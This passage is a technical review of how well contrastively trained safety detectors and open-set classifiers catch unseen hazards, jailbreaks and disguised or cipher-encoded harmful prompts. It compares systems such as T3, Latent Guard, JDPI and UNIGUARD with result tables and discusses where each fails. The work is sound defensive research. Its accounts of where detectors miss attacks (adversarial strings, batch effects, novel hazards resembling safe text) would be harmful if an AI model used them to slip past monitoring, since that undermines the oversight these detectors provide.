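They then improved an ordinary cross-entropy classifier with longer training, stronger image alterations and label smoothing (which makes the training labels less absolute), and used its largest logit to score how likely each image was to belong to a known class. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, AUROC rose from the previously reported 0.577 to 0.830, compared with 0.793 for the best specialised method. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better classifiers.

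The relationship was weaker on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where Vaze and colleagues compared many architectures on 1,000 known classes. The correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes that differed greatly from the known ones and 0.88 for more similar ones. One vision transformer did not follow the trend, but it had the advantage of pretraining on categories that the test treated as unseen. To avoid this, Vaze and colleagues did not use ImageNet pretraining in their tests on birds, cars and aircraft. A safety detector built on a pretrained language model has the same advantage, which is hard to remove.

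High accuracy can also mislead when the known classes are too easy to tell apart. Xu, Keuper and Kao tested small image classifiers on blue rectangles, an unknown class. The two-class network could separate blue circles from red rectangles perfectly by colour. The three-class network, which also needed shape, reached only 95% accuracy but was better at rejecting blue rectangles under all three scores they tried. Similarly, a safety detector that perfectly separates phishing requests from cake recipes may be worse at spotting a new hazard than one that makes some mistakes on a harder set of safe examples.

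Xu, Keuper and Kao found a similar benefit on CIFAR-100. They divided its 100 classes into five groups of 20, each containing one class from every broad category, and held out one group as the unknown classes. Training on more of the other groups improved detection of the unknown classes, while accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same.

### Contrastive training and unknowns that resemble known classes

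Older benchmarks often make unknown classes too easy to reject. In one that Vaze and colleagues criticise, a network might train on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bees, porcupines and babies. Success might come from recognising the categories or just from detecting low-level differences between the two sets of pictures. Vaze and colleagues built a harder benchmark that draws known and unknown classes from the same domain, so a network trained on 100 bird species has to reject other bird species. They sorted the unknown species by similarity to the known ones, using labels for 312 visual attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast.

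Unknown classes were much harder to detect when they resembled known ones. The improved classifier's AUROC fell from 0.883 on the easiest unknown birds to 0.793 on the harder ones, and from 0.940 to 0.822 on cars. By contrast, using ten times as many unknown ImageNet classes reduced performance by only about 0.006. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the underlying problem, in which networks confidently mistake a new category for the known one it resembles.

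Contrastive training might help here because it pulls each known class into a compact cluster and leaves more of the space empty. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2023), in *Contrastive Open Set Recognition*, developed this idea into a method called ConOSR, which adapts the supervised contrastive loss to partial labels so that it can use label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing moves some of each label's weight to the other classes. With 100 bird species and a smoothing level of 0.3, the correct species gets 0.703 and every other species gets 0.003. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, and ConOSR uses these blends as stand-ins for unknown classes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, also use a contrastive loss with artificial unknowns, but divide the unknowns into several classes guided by the known ones.

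In October 2026, Bahavan and colleagues directly compared several ways of training the same 50-layer network, averaging three runs of each. The table gives AUROC on easy and then hard unknowns, with the maximum softmax probability as the score.

| Training method | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.732 / 0.684 | 0.769 / 0.751 | 0.875 / 0.795 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.749 / 0.665 | 0.771 / 0.755 | 0.864 / 0.788 |
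| Supervised contrastive with label smoothing | 0.767 / 0.688 | 0.803 / 0.748 | 0.885 / 0.787 |
| ConOSR | 0.794 / 0.706 | 0.828 / 0.777 | 0.897 / 0.809 |

Ordinary supervised contrastive training made almost no difference. Averaged over the three datasets, it gained 0.002 over cross-entropy on easy unknowns and lost 0.008 on hard ones, which resemble the known classes. ConOSR gained 0.047 on easy unknowns and less than half that, 0.020, on hard ones. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from the partial labels and blended images.

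Even these gains are small compared with the effect of the training recipe. On birds, the cross-entropy classifier that Vaze and colleagues tuned reached 0.883 and 0.793 when its largest logit was used as the score, while ConOSR reached 0.810 and 0.699 in the newer experiments. Both used 50-layer networks pretrained on photographs of places, but the pretraining methods differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that contrastive training matters most.

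Bahavan and colleagues propose adjusting label smoothing for each image. They show that the contrastive losses in their study have one term that pulls an image toward its class and another that spreads images apart, and that labels affect only the pull. Their method smooths labels heavily for images that already stand out, which weakens the pull, and lightly for images close to another class. Clusters became tighter in 11 of 12 comparisons and moved further apart in all 12. But with the maximum softmax score, average AUROC on hard unknowns rose by only 0.008 for supervised contrastive training and by less than 0.002 for each of the other three methods. Making the clusters of known classes tighter and further apart evidently does little to help detect unknown classes that look like them.

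In one respect, a safety detector's task is easier than that of these classifiers. If it misclassifies a new hazard as fraud, it still blocks it. The familiarity trap is dangerous only when a new hazard resembles something safe, as with the request about moving small things around a girlfriend's flat, which reads much like a question about tidying or decorating.

### Familiar features that go missing

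Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that deep open-set detectors mostly reject an unknown image because it lacks familiar features, not because they detect new ones. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs learns to respond to features such as ears and muzzles. A lorry activates these features only weakly, so its largest logit is low and the detector rejects it without representing its wheels.

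They tested this partly by counting the features that each image activated above a set level. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, an image from a known class activated about 10 features, and one from a held-out class about 6. They also replaced the objects in images with blurred copies to find which features depended on the object and not on its background. For the held-out image with the strongest novelty signal, weaker responses from features that normally detect a known object accounted for 83% of the drop in the top logit.

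The hypothesis also leads to predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer checked:

- Logits should work better than distances, because they use only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.597.
- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on extra classes should sharpen the familiar features. Adding 80 classes to a network with 10 known ones raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

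The last result supports training a safety detector on many varied hazards, even though the network may not learn to represent new ones. After the extra training, held-out images still activated fewer features than known images, and the Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of only 0.588.

If safety embeddings work in the same way, how a detector classifies a new hazard depends on how it treats missing features. Suppose a detector has learned features of fraud, weapons and hate speech, and the abuse request activates none of them. An ordinary safe/unsafe classifier may treat their absence as evidence of safety. An open-set system would also check whether the request lacks the familiar features of safe prompts and, if so, label it unknown, though that label alone is no reason to block the request.

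In another failure that Dietterich and Guyer describe, an image contains both a familiar object and a new one, and the detector misses the new one because the familiar object produces a high logit. The same could easily happen with text, such as a long prompt containing pages of ordinary correspondence and a one-sentence harmful request. Scoring each part separately, as Dietterich and Guyer suggest for images, would help.

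### How training on known anomalies can hurt

Safety teams have examples of many hazards, but training a detector on labelled examples of some anomalies can make it worse at finding others. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies and found that the additional labels could help or harm detection, depending on the kind of anomaly in the test.

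Training a detector on known anomalies can make it miss new ones. Suppose the embeddings of safe examples cluster around (0, 0) and those of known anomalies around (10, 0). A detector trained only on the safe examples might score an input by its distance from (0, 0), so a new anomaly at (−6, 0) would score 6 and stand out. A detector trained to separate the safe examples from the known anomalies might instead use the first coordinate as its score. The new anomaly would then score −6, which would make it look safer than nearly every safe example.

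Contrastive training on known hazards also carries this risk, and it changes the embedding as well. If the training data doesn't lead the encoder to separate a new hazard from safe prompts, the encoder may place it among them, where neither score would detect it.

Ignoring the known anomalies doesn't guarantee detection either. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs are relevant. Any useful detector has to let some inputs through, and a new class could consist entirely of those inputs. A claim that a detector will catch unseen hazards therefore depends partly on assumptions about what those hazards look like.

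### Unfamiliar prompts and hazardous prompts

People constantly send chatbots harmless prompts that differ from anything in a safety team's training data. They ask about newly released films, paste in code in obscure languages, and invent games. Even a perfect open-set detector will flag these prompts along with new hazards.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 show new hazards and 50,000 are new but harmless. A detector that flags 90% of both groups and none of the familiar prompts would look excellent at detecting novelty. However, it would flag 900 hazardous prompts and 45,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be for hazards.

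A lower threshold for novelty can't fix this, because new hazards and new harmless prompts look equally novel. If the detector could still catch 90% of new hazards while flagging only 1% of new harmless prompts, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. To distinguish the two groups this well, it would need some representation of harm that extends beyond the known hazards. A similar objection to detectors trained on safe data alone appears in work on representational contrastive scoring, which compares inputs with both safe and harmful examples.

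### Modelling only acceptable prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) offers the best evidence that this approach can work for safety anyway. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 ordinary prompts in public instruction datasets and flags anything that departs from them. It trains on no harmful examples, so it can't learn a shortcut that happens to accompany an "unsafe" label. T3 takes its embeddings from three unmodified general-purpose text models, so its results are evidence about open-set detection and not about safety embeddings.

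T3 draws a ball around the embedding of each safe reference prompt, just large enough to include its k nearest reference neighbours. For a new prompt, it records whether the embedding falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to include its k nearest neighbours in the batch under test, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside and what share do. These four measurements, taken with each of the three text models, give twelve numbers per prompt. A statistical model fitted to safe prompts then measures how unusual those numbers are. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, and the figures below are for the one-class support vector machine unless stated otherwise.

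On six collections of toxic or hateful comments, AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. PolyGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. T3 was much less consistent on harmful requests, which are closer to the hazards that a chatbot's detector has to find:

| Test collection | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.860 |
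| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.801 |

Ganguly and colleagues also report an error rate that appears to be the share of harmful prompts T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. They describe it instead as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the first definition better. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of safe ones. In another, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, it is 25.17%, which matches 151 of the harmful prompts and again no whole number of safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 misses 2% of the offensive comments in the OffensEval collection and 59% of the requests in HarmBench.

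Most of these tests can't separate harm from unfamiliarity, because the safe and harmful examples come from different sources. For example, T3 had an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that violated policies in human resources, but the safe prompts in that test came from general instruction datasets. A harmless question about parental leave might have looked just as unusual. Ganguly and colleagues report that when the "safe" set consists of mathematics problems, nearly all the methods they compared can reject philosophy, literature and cooking almost perfectly, though none of those subjects is hazardous.

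Harmful requests can also look very typical of the safe training data. Ganguly and colleagues scored text embeddings by Mahalanobis distance and obtained an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. Both are well below 0.5, so a random harmful request usually lay closer to the centre of the safe training data than a random safe test prompt did.

T3 does far better than this on AdvBench, but much of its advantage may depend on how the tests batch the prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two features that use the test batch, the error rate on four test collections rose from under 2% to 21–35%. In the toxicity tests, a batch can contain up to 10,000 harmful examples from one collection, so each example is likely to have close neighbours, which makes its ball small and leaves few safe reference prompts inside it. In live traffic, a rare hazardous prompt would arrive among ordinary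 ones. Its ball could be much larger, and the two features might no longer detect it.

Two of the tests are more encouraging. OR-Bench contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that models tend to refuse because they look suspicious. After training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, T3 separated the remaining harmless prompts from the harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.934. This suggests that general-purpose embeddings contain information that distinguishes harmful prompts from ones that only look suspicious, at least when the detector has seen plenty of similar safe prompts. In the other test, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as students' questions. But the safe prompts in that test came from an ordinary instruction dataset, so T3 might have detected the unusual style of the disguise rather than the harm.

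T3 performed at about chance on a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people had preferred one response to the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. The labels are a poor guide to harm, because the pairs often differ by only a few words and many of the supposedly safe responses contain profanity. The result still illustrates a limit of typicality measures, which can hardly distinguish a harmful prompt from a safe one when the two differ by a few words and have almost identical embeddings.

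Ganguly and colleagues propose combining T3 with a slower system that reasons about intent in borderline cases. This is a sensible use for a novelty detector because it reduces the number of prompts that need careful review. In the million-prompt example, the slower system would receive 45,900 prompts instead of a million, and would still have to identify the 900 hazardous ones.

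## Contrastively trained safety detectors tested on new hazards, attacks and datasets

T3 learns only from safe prompts, so its score rises both for a new hazard and for a question about a newly released film. A contrastive detector also learns from harmful examples, so it might learn something about harm that carries over to new cases. Researchers have tested several such detectors outside their training data. Some tests used new harmful concepts, others used new attack styles, and in others much of the change was in the format.

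### An image-prompt filter and 145 unseen concepts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, ran an early test of this kind. Their filter checks the prompts that people type into image generators. It has a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and blocks any prompt whose embedding lies close to a concept on the list. (Zhao and colleagues later gave the name Latent Guard to a different system, which monitors a language model's activations.)

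Liu and colleagues collected 723 harmful concepts and had a language model write image prompts about each. The model then rewrote every unsafe prompt to remove only the harmful concept, so that "a man gets murdered" could become "a man gets kissed". They trained the filter on 578 of the concepts, using 32,528 unsafe prompts and as many safe rewrites, and kept the other 145 concepts for testing.

Liu and colleagues build the filter by training a small layer on top of the frozen text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The layer takes a concept and a prompt, gives more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept, and outputs one embedding for the concept and one for the prompt. A prompt therefore has a different embedding for each concept on the list.

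Training uses the supervised contrastive loss, with the concept as the anchor and an unsafe prompt about that concept as the only positive. The negatives are the prompt's safe rewrite, the other safe prompts in the batch, and the unsafe prompts about other concepts. Training pushes a prompt about murder away from the concept "fascism", just as it pushes away a prompt about kissing. The loss never pulls different hazards together, and collapsing all unsafe prompts to one point would increase the loss, so this isn't a safety embedding in the strict sense. For 93% of unsafe test prompts, the nearest concept was the one the prompt was about, which shows that the embedding still distinguishes between concepts.

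The table gives AUROC for three kinds of test prompt. In the synonym set, a language model replaced the concept with another word for it. In the adversarial set, an optimisation procedure replaced it with a nonsense string that the text encoder maps to nearly the same embedding as the concept. The last column shows BERTScore, which compares pretrained word embeddings and has no safety training.

| Test prompts | Filter, trained concepts | Filter, unseen concepts | BERTScore, unseen concepts |
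|---|---|---|---|
| Concept named outright | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.832 |
| Synonym | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.622 |
| Adversarial string | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.556 |

On unseen concepts, the filter's score fell by 0.041 in the set where prompts named the concept outright, and by almost nothing in the other two sets. Training on 578 concepts evidently taught the filter to judge whether a prompt is about a given concept, including concepts it was not trained on.

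That skill is different from recognising harm, though, because Liu and colleagues put the names of the 145 unseen concepts on the filter's list before testing it. To catch the request about moving small things around a girlfriend's flat, a team using such a filter would first have to think of adding "psychological manipulation". With the right concepts on the list, even a plain word search correctly classified 89.5% of the outright prompts about unseen concepts, compared with 86.7% for the filter. On synonyms, the word search fell to 48.2%, while the filter scored 82.4%.

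Liu and colleagues also shortened the list and tested the filter on Unsafe Diffusion, a collection of image prompts from other researchers. Accuracy was 79.4% with all 578 training concepts on the list, 60.0% with half of them, and 54.8% with a tenth. The filter had trained on the deleted concepts but was still much less accurate without their names on the list. If its embedding had a general region for harmful prompts, deleting names should have reduced accuracy far less.

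The unseen concepts are also closer to the training data than the word "unseen" suggests. Liu and colleagues list "shoot", "skank" and "bimbo" among the unseen concepts and "physical abuse" among the trained ones, so the filter had already been trained on violence when it was tested on shooting. Some of the labels have little to do with harm. For example, a prompt about a bimbo sunbathing by a pool counts as unsafe because it contains the concept "bimbo". The test therefore covers new topics that are mostly similar to those in training and are named in advance.

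When Liu and colleagues removed the safe prompts from their contrastive detector's training loss, AUROC on synonyms of unseen concepts fell from 0.913 to 0.611, about the same as BERTScore. This is consistent with the theoretical argument for hard negatives. But because the experiment removed every safe prompt, it can't separate the benefit of using close rewrites of unsafe prompts from the benefit of having any safe examples.

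### What encoders separate before safety training

General-purpose sentence encoders provide a baseline for contrastively trained safety detectors. Many of these encoders were also trained contrastively, but on ordinary text, such as paraphrase pairs or questions with their answers. Kim and colleagues measured how far apart eleven of these encoders place harmful prompts and similar harmless ones.

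Raw cosine similarities aren't comparable between encoders. Two random prompts have an average similarity of 0.09 in one of the eleven and 0.72 in another. Kim and colleagues therefore rescale each value:

normalised similarity = (similarity − random average) / (1 − random average)

A score of 0 means two prompts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means the encoder maps them to vectors pointing in the same direction.

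They applied this to 250 matched pairs, most of them from XSTest, a dataset that tests whether chatbots refuse harmless questions. The encoders did best on figurative language, with an average similarity of 0.36, and worst on history, at 0.64. Most encoders barely separated a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to. Fictional settings were also difficult, at 0.59, because the encoders represented stealing a car in a video game much like stealing a real one.

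For a broader test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of the 939 Do-Not-Answer prompts by changing a few words, then measured the similarity between each original and its closest safe version. The averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. Larger versions of one encoder did better than smaller ones, giving lower similarities. Another encoder did worse after extra training on sentence pairs that people had labelled as implying or contradicting each other, with its average rising from 0.68 to 0.73.

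These distances mean that a detector that flags anything close to a known unsafe prompt will also flag many harmless questions on the same subject, unless further training moves the harmless and unsafe prompts apart. The encoders may still contain information about harm, since a well-placed boundary can separate two nearby prompts.

### JDPI, step by step

Qiu and Li added that further training in November 2026. Their detector, JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), is the closest match to the safety embedding described earlier because it learns only from the labels "harmful" and "benign".

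It begins with a general-purpose sentence encoder and about 16,000 pairs of examples, which match if both examples have the same label. The encoder then trains on the CoSENT loss:

L = log(1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp[λ(sₙ − sₚ)])

Here sₚ is the cosine similarity of a matching pair, sₙ is that of a mismatched pair, and the sums cover every combination of matching and mismatched pairs in the batch. λ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference between sₚ and sₙ. Suppose λ is 20 and the batch has one pair of each kind. If the matching pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the mismatched pair 0.7, the order is wrong and the loss is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. If training lowers the mismatched pair's similarity to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.13.

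Unlike the triplet loss, CoSENT has no margin at which it stops, so it keeps falling until every matching pair has a similarity of 1 and every mismatched pair has a similarity of −1, which is class collapse. Qiu and Li's encoder came fairly close to this. After training on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and disguised prompts, they report a silhouette score of 0.91 for harmful against benign prompts. The score compares how near examples lie to their own group and to the next one, and its maximum is 1. Among clusters of harmful prompts it was only 0.22, so the encoder retained little clear grouping by kind of harm.

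Qiu and Li then apply their distance rule, using the centres of between 4 and 12 clusters per class as prototypes. From a new input's cosine distances to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and the nearest benign one, d_b, they compute

score = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

They choose the temperature T and the alarm threshold on separate validation examples. With T = 0.5, a phishing request at a distance of 0.1 from a harmful prototype and 1.5 from a benign one scores 0.94. If the psychological abuse request were 0.7 from a harmful prototype and 0.6 from a benign one, it would score 0.45 and not trigger the alarm at a threshold of 0.5, even though it was far from every prototype.

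Contrastive tuning helps within a dataset. It raised JDPI's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on WildGuardMix, 16.5 on WildJailbreak (another collection of disguised prompts), 9.1 on BeaverTails (questions with a chatbot's answers) and 18.0 on TomGibbs (conversations with instructions hidden in word-substitution ciphers). Part of this gain comes from fitting the embedding space to the distance rule, which counts irrelevant directions that a linear classifier can learn to discount. Tuning raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the same embeddings by 3.8 to 12.6 points.

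### How JDPI transfers between datasets

Qiu and Li then applied the detector built on each dataset to the other three without further adjustment. The table gives JDPI's AUROC, with tuning datasets in rows and test datasets in columns.

| Tuned on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.744 | 0.831 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.778 |
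| BeaverTails | 0.814 | 0.728 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| TomGibbs | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.666 | 0.964 |

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so the two excellent transfers between them are not independent tests. Over the other ten transfers, the average AUROC is 0.728 and the average accuracy is 68.0%. More than half of the examples in each dataset are harmful, so flagging every input would give 56.6% accuracy on the same ten tests. A detector with 95% accuracy on the dataset it was trained on can therefore lose more than half of its advantage over flagging every input when it is tested on another dataset.

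It is hard to know how much of this loss comes from new harms. Moving from WildJailbreak to BeaverTails changes the input from a prompt to a question with an answer, and makes the label depend on the answer. Moving to or from TomGibbs adds or removes a cipher. All four datasets cover a mixture of harms, and Qiu and Li didn't remove any category from training, so a transfer might involve no unseen hazard. The scores measure generalization to a new dataset, where a contrastive embedding can perform very badly.

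Qiu and Li emphasise a different comparison, between the prototypes and the linear classifier. Over all 12 transfers, the prototypes averaged 71.92% accuracy and the classifier 70.33%. The average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.769 and 0.764, which suggests that most of the accuracy difference comes from where the thresholds fell rather than from better ranking. With TomGibbs as the source, for instance, the classifier flagged 72% to 91% of benign inputs in the other datasets, while JDPI flagged 35% to 42%. However, JDPI missed more harmful inputs over the 12 transfers, 26% compared with the classifier's 17%. All of these figures come from a single random seed.

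Both detectors use the same contrastively tuned encoder, so comparing them tests only the decision rule and can't show whether contrastive training helped or hurt on unfamiliar data. That would require running the same transfer tests with the original encoder and with one tuned by an ordinary classification loss. The large gains from tuning that Qiu and Li report all come from training and testing on the same dataset, where a surface correlate of the label is as useful as a real feature of harm.

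A comparison with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier released by Meta, suggests how much JDPI's performance depends on familiar data. After tuning on each dataset, JDPI had an AUROC 0.173 to 0.310 higher than Llama Guard's. Llama Guard was not tuned on these datasets, so the ten transfers are a fairer comparison. JDPI's average lead on the transfers is only about 0.04, and Llama Guard is ahead on WildJailbreak and BeaverTails.

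TomGibbs also gives more direct evidence about surface correlates, because some of its benign conversations are innocent throughout, while others contain harmful or toxic vocabulary but pursue a harmless goal. Qiu and Li scored each conversation after every turn, including the earlier turns each time, and counted it as flagged if the detector flagged any turn. JDPI flagged none of the 168 innocent conversations, 45% of the 160 with toxic vocabulary, and about 96% of the harmful ones. Vocabulary evidently raises the score considerably, but it can't be the only influence, because JDPI flagged harmful conversations more than twice as often as harmless ones with toxic vocabulary. The data was familiar to JDPI, so these results probably understate the problem.

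Qiu and Li also tried to restore some structure within the harmful class by clustering the harmful examples and training the encoder to separate the clusters. On WildGuardMix, five rounds of this raised the silhouette score among harmful clusters from 0.22 to 0.89. But the score between harmful and benign examples fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961. There are theoretical reasons to think the extra structure might help with an unseen hazard, but the experiment measured detection only within the dataset, so it did not test this. The clusters also came from the encoder itself, so they may not correspond to kinds of harm.

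### Detectors and defences tested on new attacks

JDPI's scores depend on distances to both harmful and benign examples. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for using both. It covers models that accept images as well as text, which gives attackers more places to hide a request. Earlier lightweight detectors for these models often learned only from benign inputs, as T3 does, and Hua and colleagues found that they tend to confuse unfamiliar benign inputs with malicious ones.

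Their alternative is a representation-based monitor that uses the model's internal activations from layers where safety information is strongest. They train a small projection to separate benign from malicious inputs as widely as possible. "Contrastive" in the method's name refers to the score, which compares an input's closeness to malicious and benign examples. One version measures closeness with Mahalanobis distance and the other with nearest neighbours.

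Comparing an input's distances from benign and malicious examples can avoid some of a one-class detector's false alarms. Suppose a one-class detector flags anything more than 5 units from the benign examples. It would flag a harmless question about a medical scan that lies 8 units from the benign examples and 11 from the malicious ones. A contrastive detector, which subtracts the second distance from the first, would score the question 8 − 11 = −3 and classify it as benign. Both detectors would catch a new attack that lies 8 units from the benign examples and 6 from the malicious ones, since its contrastive score is +2.

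The contrastive score can miss new hazards that the one-class detector would catch. For example, a new hazard that lies 8 units from the benign examples and 11 from the malicious ones gets the same score as the medical question, so it passes. Contrastive scoring therefore reduces false alarms on new harmless inputs, but its ability to detect new harmful inputs depends on how closely they resemble old ones.

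Hua and colleagues report that both versions outperformed earlier detectors on a test of unseen attack types. This is useful for a service whose users keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests, but a new type of attack does not necessarily involve a new kind of harm.

Simko and colleagues also concentrate on attacks, but their triplet loss changes the language model itself. For each harmful example, training pulls the model's internal representation toward the average of the harmful ones and pushes it away from the original model's representation. They want a kind of collapse, because one purpose is to stop the model from giving detailed answers to particular harmful requests. Under attacks that manipulate the input embeddings directly, a model trained with the best version of their method gave harmful answers for 5% of 41 test behaviours, compared with 29% for an earlier defence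 called circuit breakers and 90% for the original model.

The test of generalization used random capital letters and translations into five languages. Even for the variant it affected least, training moved the model's representation about 80% as far, on average, as it did for the plain version. This shows that the change carries over to new wording and formatting, but the test didn't cover whether the model would treat an unseen hazard as harmful.

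### Contrastive and ordinary training on the same data

To isolate the effect of contrastive training, researchers have to train two detectors on the same examples, one with a contrastive loss and one without, and test both on something new. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues compared their contrastively trained image-prompt filter with an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier trained on the same prompts, with the same architecture and frozen encoder. On Unsafe Diffusion, the filter was 79.4% accurate and the classifier 73.7%. On a second outside dataset, which combines unsafe prompts from one source with harmless image captions from another, the figures were 70.1% and 65.4%.

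The contrastive filter scored about five points higher than the classifier on each, but the two differed in more than their training loss. During the test, the filter had access to its list of 578 harmful concepts, which the classifier lacked. With half of the list removed, the filter's accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion was nearly 14 points below the classifier's, so the list may explain the whole advantage.

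*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, testing the same detector with and without a contrastive term. The paper focuses on input format. A request to leak private data might reach a safety detector as a chat message or as a tool call in an AI agent's log, and a detector trained on chat often misses the tool call.

A language model rewrote each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats, including conversations, agent logs and multi-agent logs. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small existing safety classifier, was then trained on the results. The training objective combines an ordinary classification loss, a supervised contrastive loss, and a calibration loss that penalises the model for being more or less confident than its accuracy justifies. A linear classifier makes the final decision.

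The contrastive part pulls together versions of the same case that have the same label. It treats everything else, including other unsafe cases, as a negative. A fraud case in an agent log should therefore move toward the same fraud case in a chat and away from a weapons case. Neither this system nor Liu and colleagues' filter pulls all hazards into one group.

Pham and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent logs in a format that did not appear in training. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each example includes a written policy, and the detector must judge whether the behaviour violates it. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe examples caught.

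| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Removing the contrastive term from the full system lowers average F1 by 20.50 points. That figure overstates the term's contribution, because the calibration loss lowers F1 when the contrastive term is absent. Without calibration in either version, the contrastive term adds 13.5 points. Ordinary training on the new formats had already added 32 points to the original model, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the contrastive loss.

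Even so, 13.5 points is a substantial gain on unfamiliar formats, and evidence from the embeddings supports it. Pham and colleagues checked how often the nearest neighbour of an example from their development set was another version of the same case. The rate was 3% in the original model, 18% after training without the contrastive term, and 43% in the full system.

They also tested other losses in place of the contrastive term. With neither the contrastive term nor a replacement, the system's average F1 was 48.2. A triplet loss raised it to 69.1, and consistency regularisation, which trains a model to respond alike to different versions of an input without pushing other inputs away, raised it to 68.4. Bringing versions of the same case into agreement therefore seems to account for most of the gain, and a contrastive loss is one way to do that. A loss based on one prototype per case gave 65.6,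 while one prototype per safety label gave only 49.6.

That last variant is the closest of the four to a safety embedding, because it organises the space around "safe" and "unsafe". Its result is discouraging for the idea that grouping all hazards together produces a representation that generalises well. However, this is only one experiment with a particular loss, and Pham and colleagues didn't try a supervised contrastive loss whose positives share only the safety label.

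Two of Pham and colleagues' benchmarks come closer to testing unseen hazards than a change of format does, because a policy can forbid something that the training data never treated as unsafe. However, the detector is still told what to look for, as it is with Liu and colleagues' list of concepts. Adding examples with policies to the training data raised F1 on PolicyGuardBench from 64.8 to 70.3 but hardly changed the other two scores. Pham and colleagues also define a shift in which the format is familiar and the safety domain is new, but they explicitly make no claim about it. Neither their comparison nor Liu and colleagues' isolates a hazard that was both absent from training and not described to the detector.

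## Classifiers and probes with a harm category or dataset left out of training

Researchers have run the missing experiment on ordinary classifiers and activation probes, removing a hazard from training and then testing for it without describing it. None of these systems uses a contrastive loss, but they are still relevant to safety embeddings. They learn from the same "safe" and "unsafe" labels and start from similar pretrained language model features, so they can pick up the same surface correlates. Fine-tuned classifiers are a closer match than probes because fine-tuning, like contrastive training, changes the encoder.

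### A guardrail with four topics removed

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) fine-tuned a small text encoder, LEG, to both label a prompt safe or unsafe and mark the words that justify the label. WildGuardMix, the main training set for this experiment, groups unsafe prompts into more than a dozen topics. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, removed all their training examples, and compared the resulting model's F1 scores with those of a version trained on all the data.

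| Topic | All topics in training | Four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

LEG's F1 on the whole WildGuardMix test set is about 87, so a perfect 100 on violence suggests that each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts. If so, false alarms are impossible, and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of unsafe prompts that LEG catches. The copyright scores would mean that LEG caught 77% of the copyright prompts after full training and 45% when that topic was left out of training.

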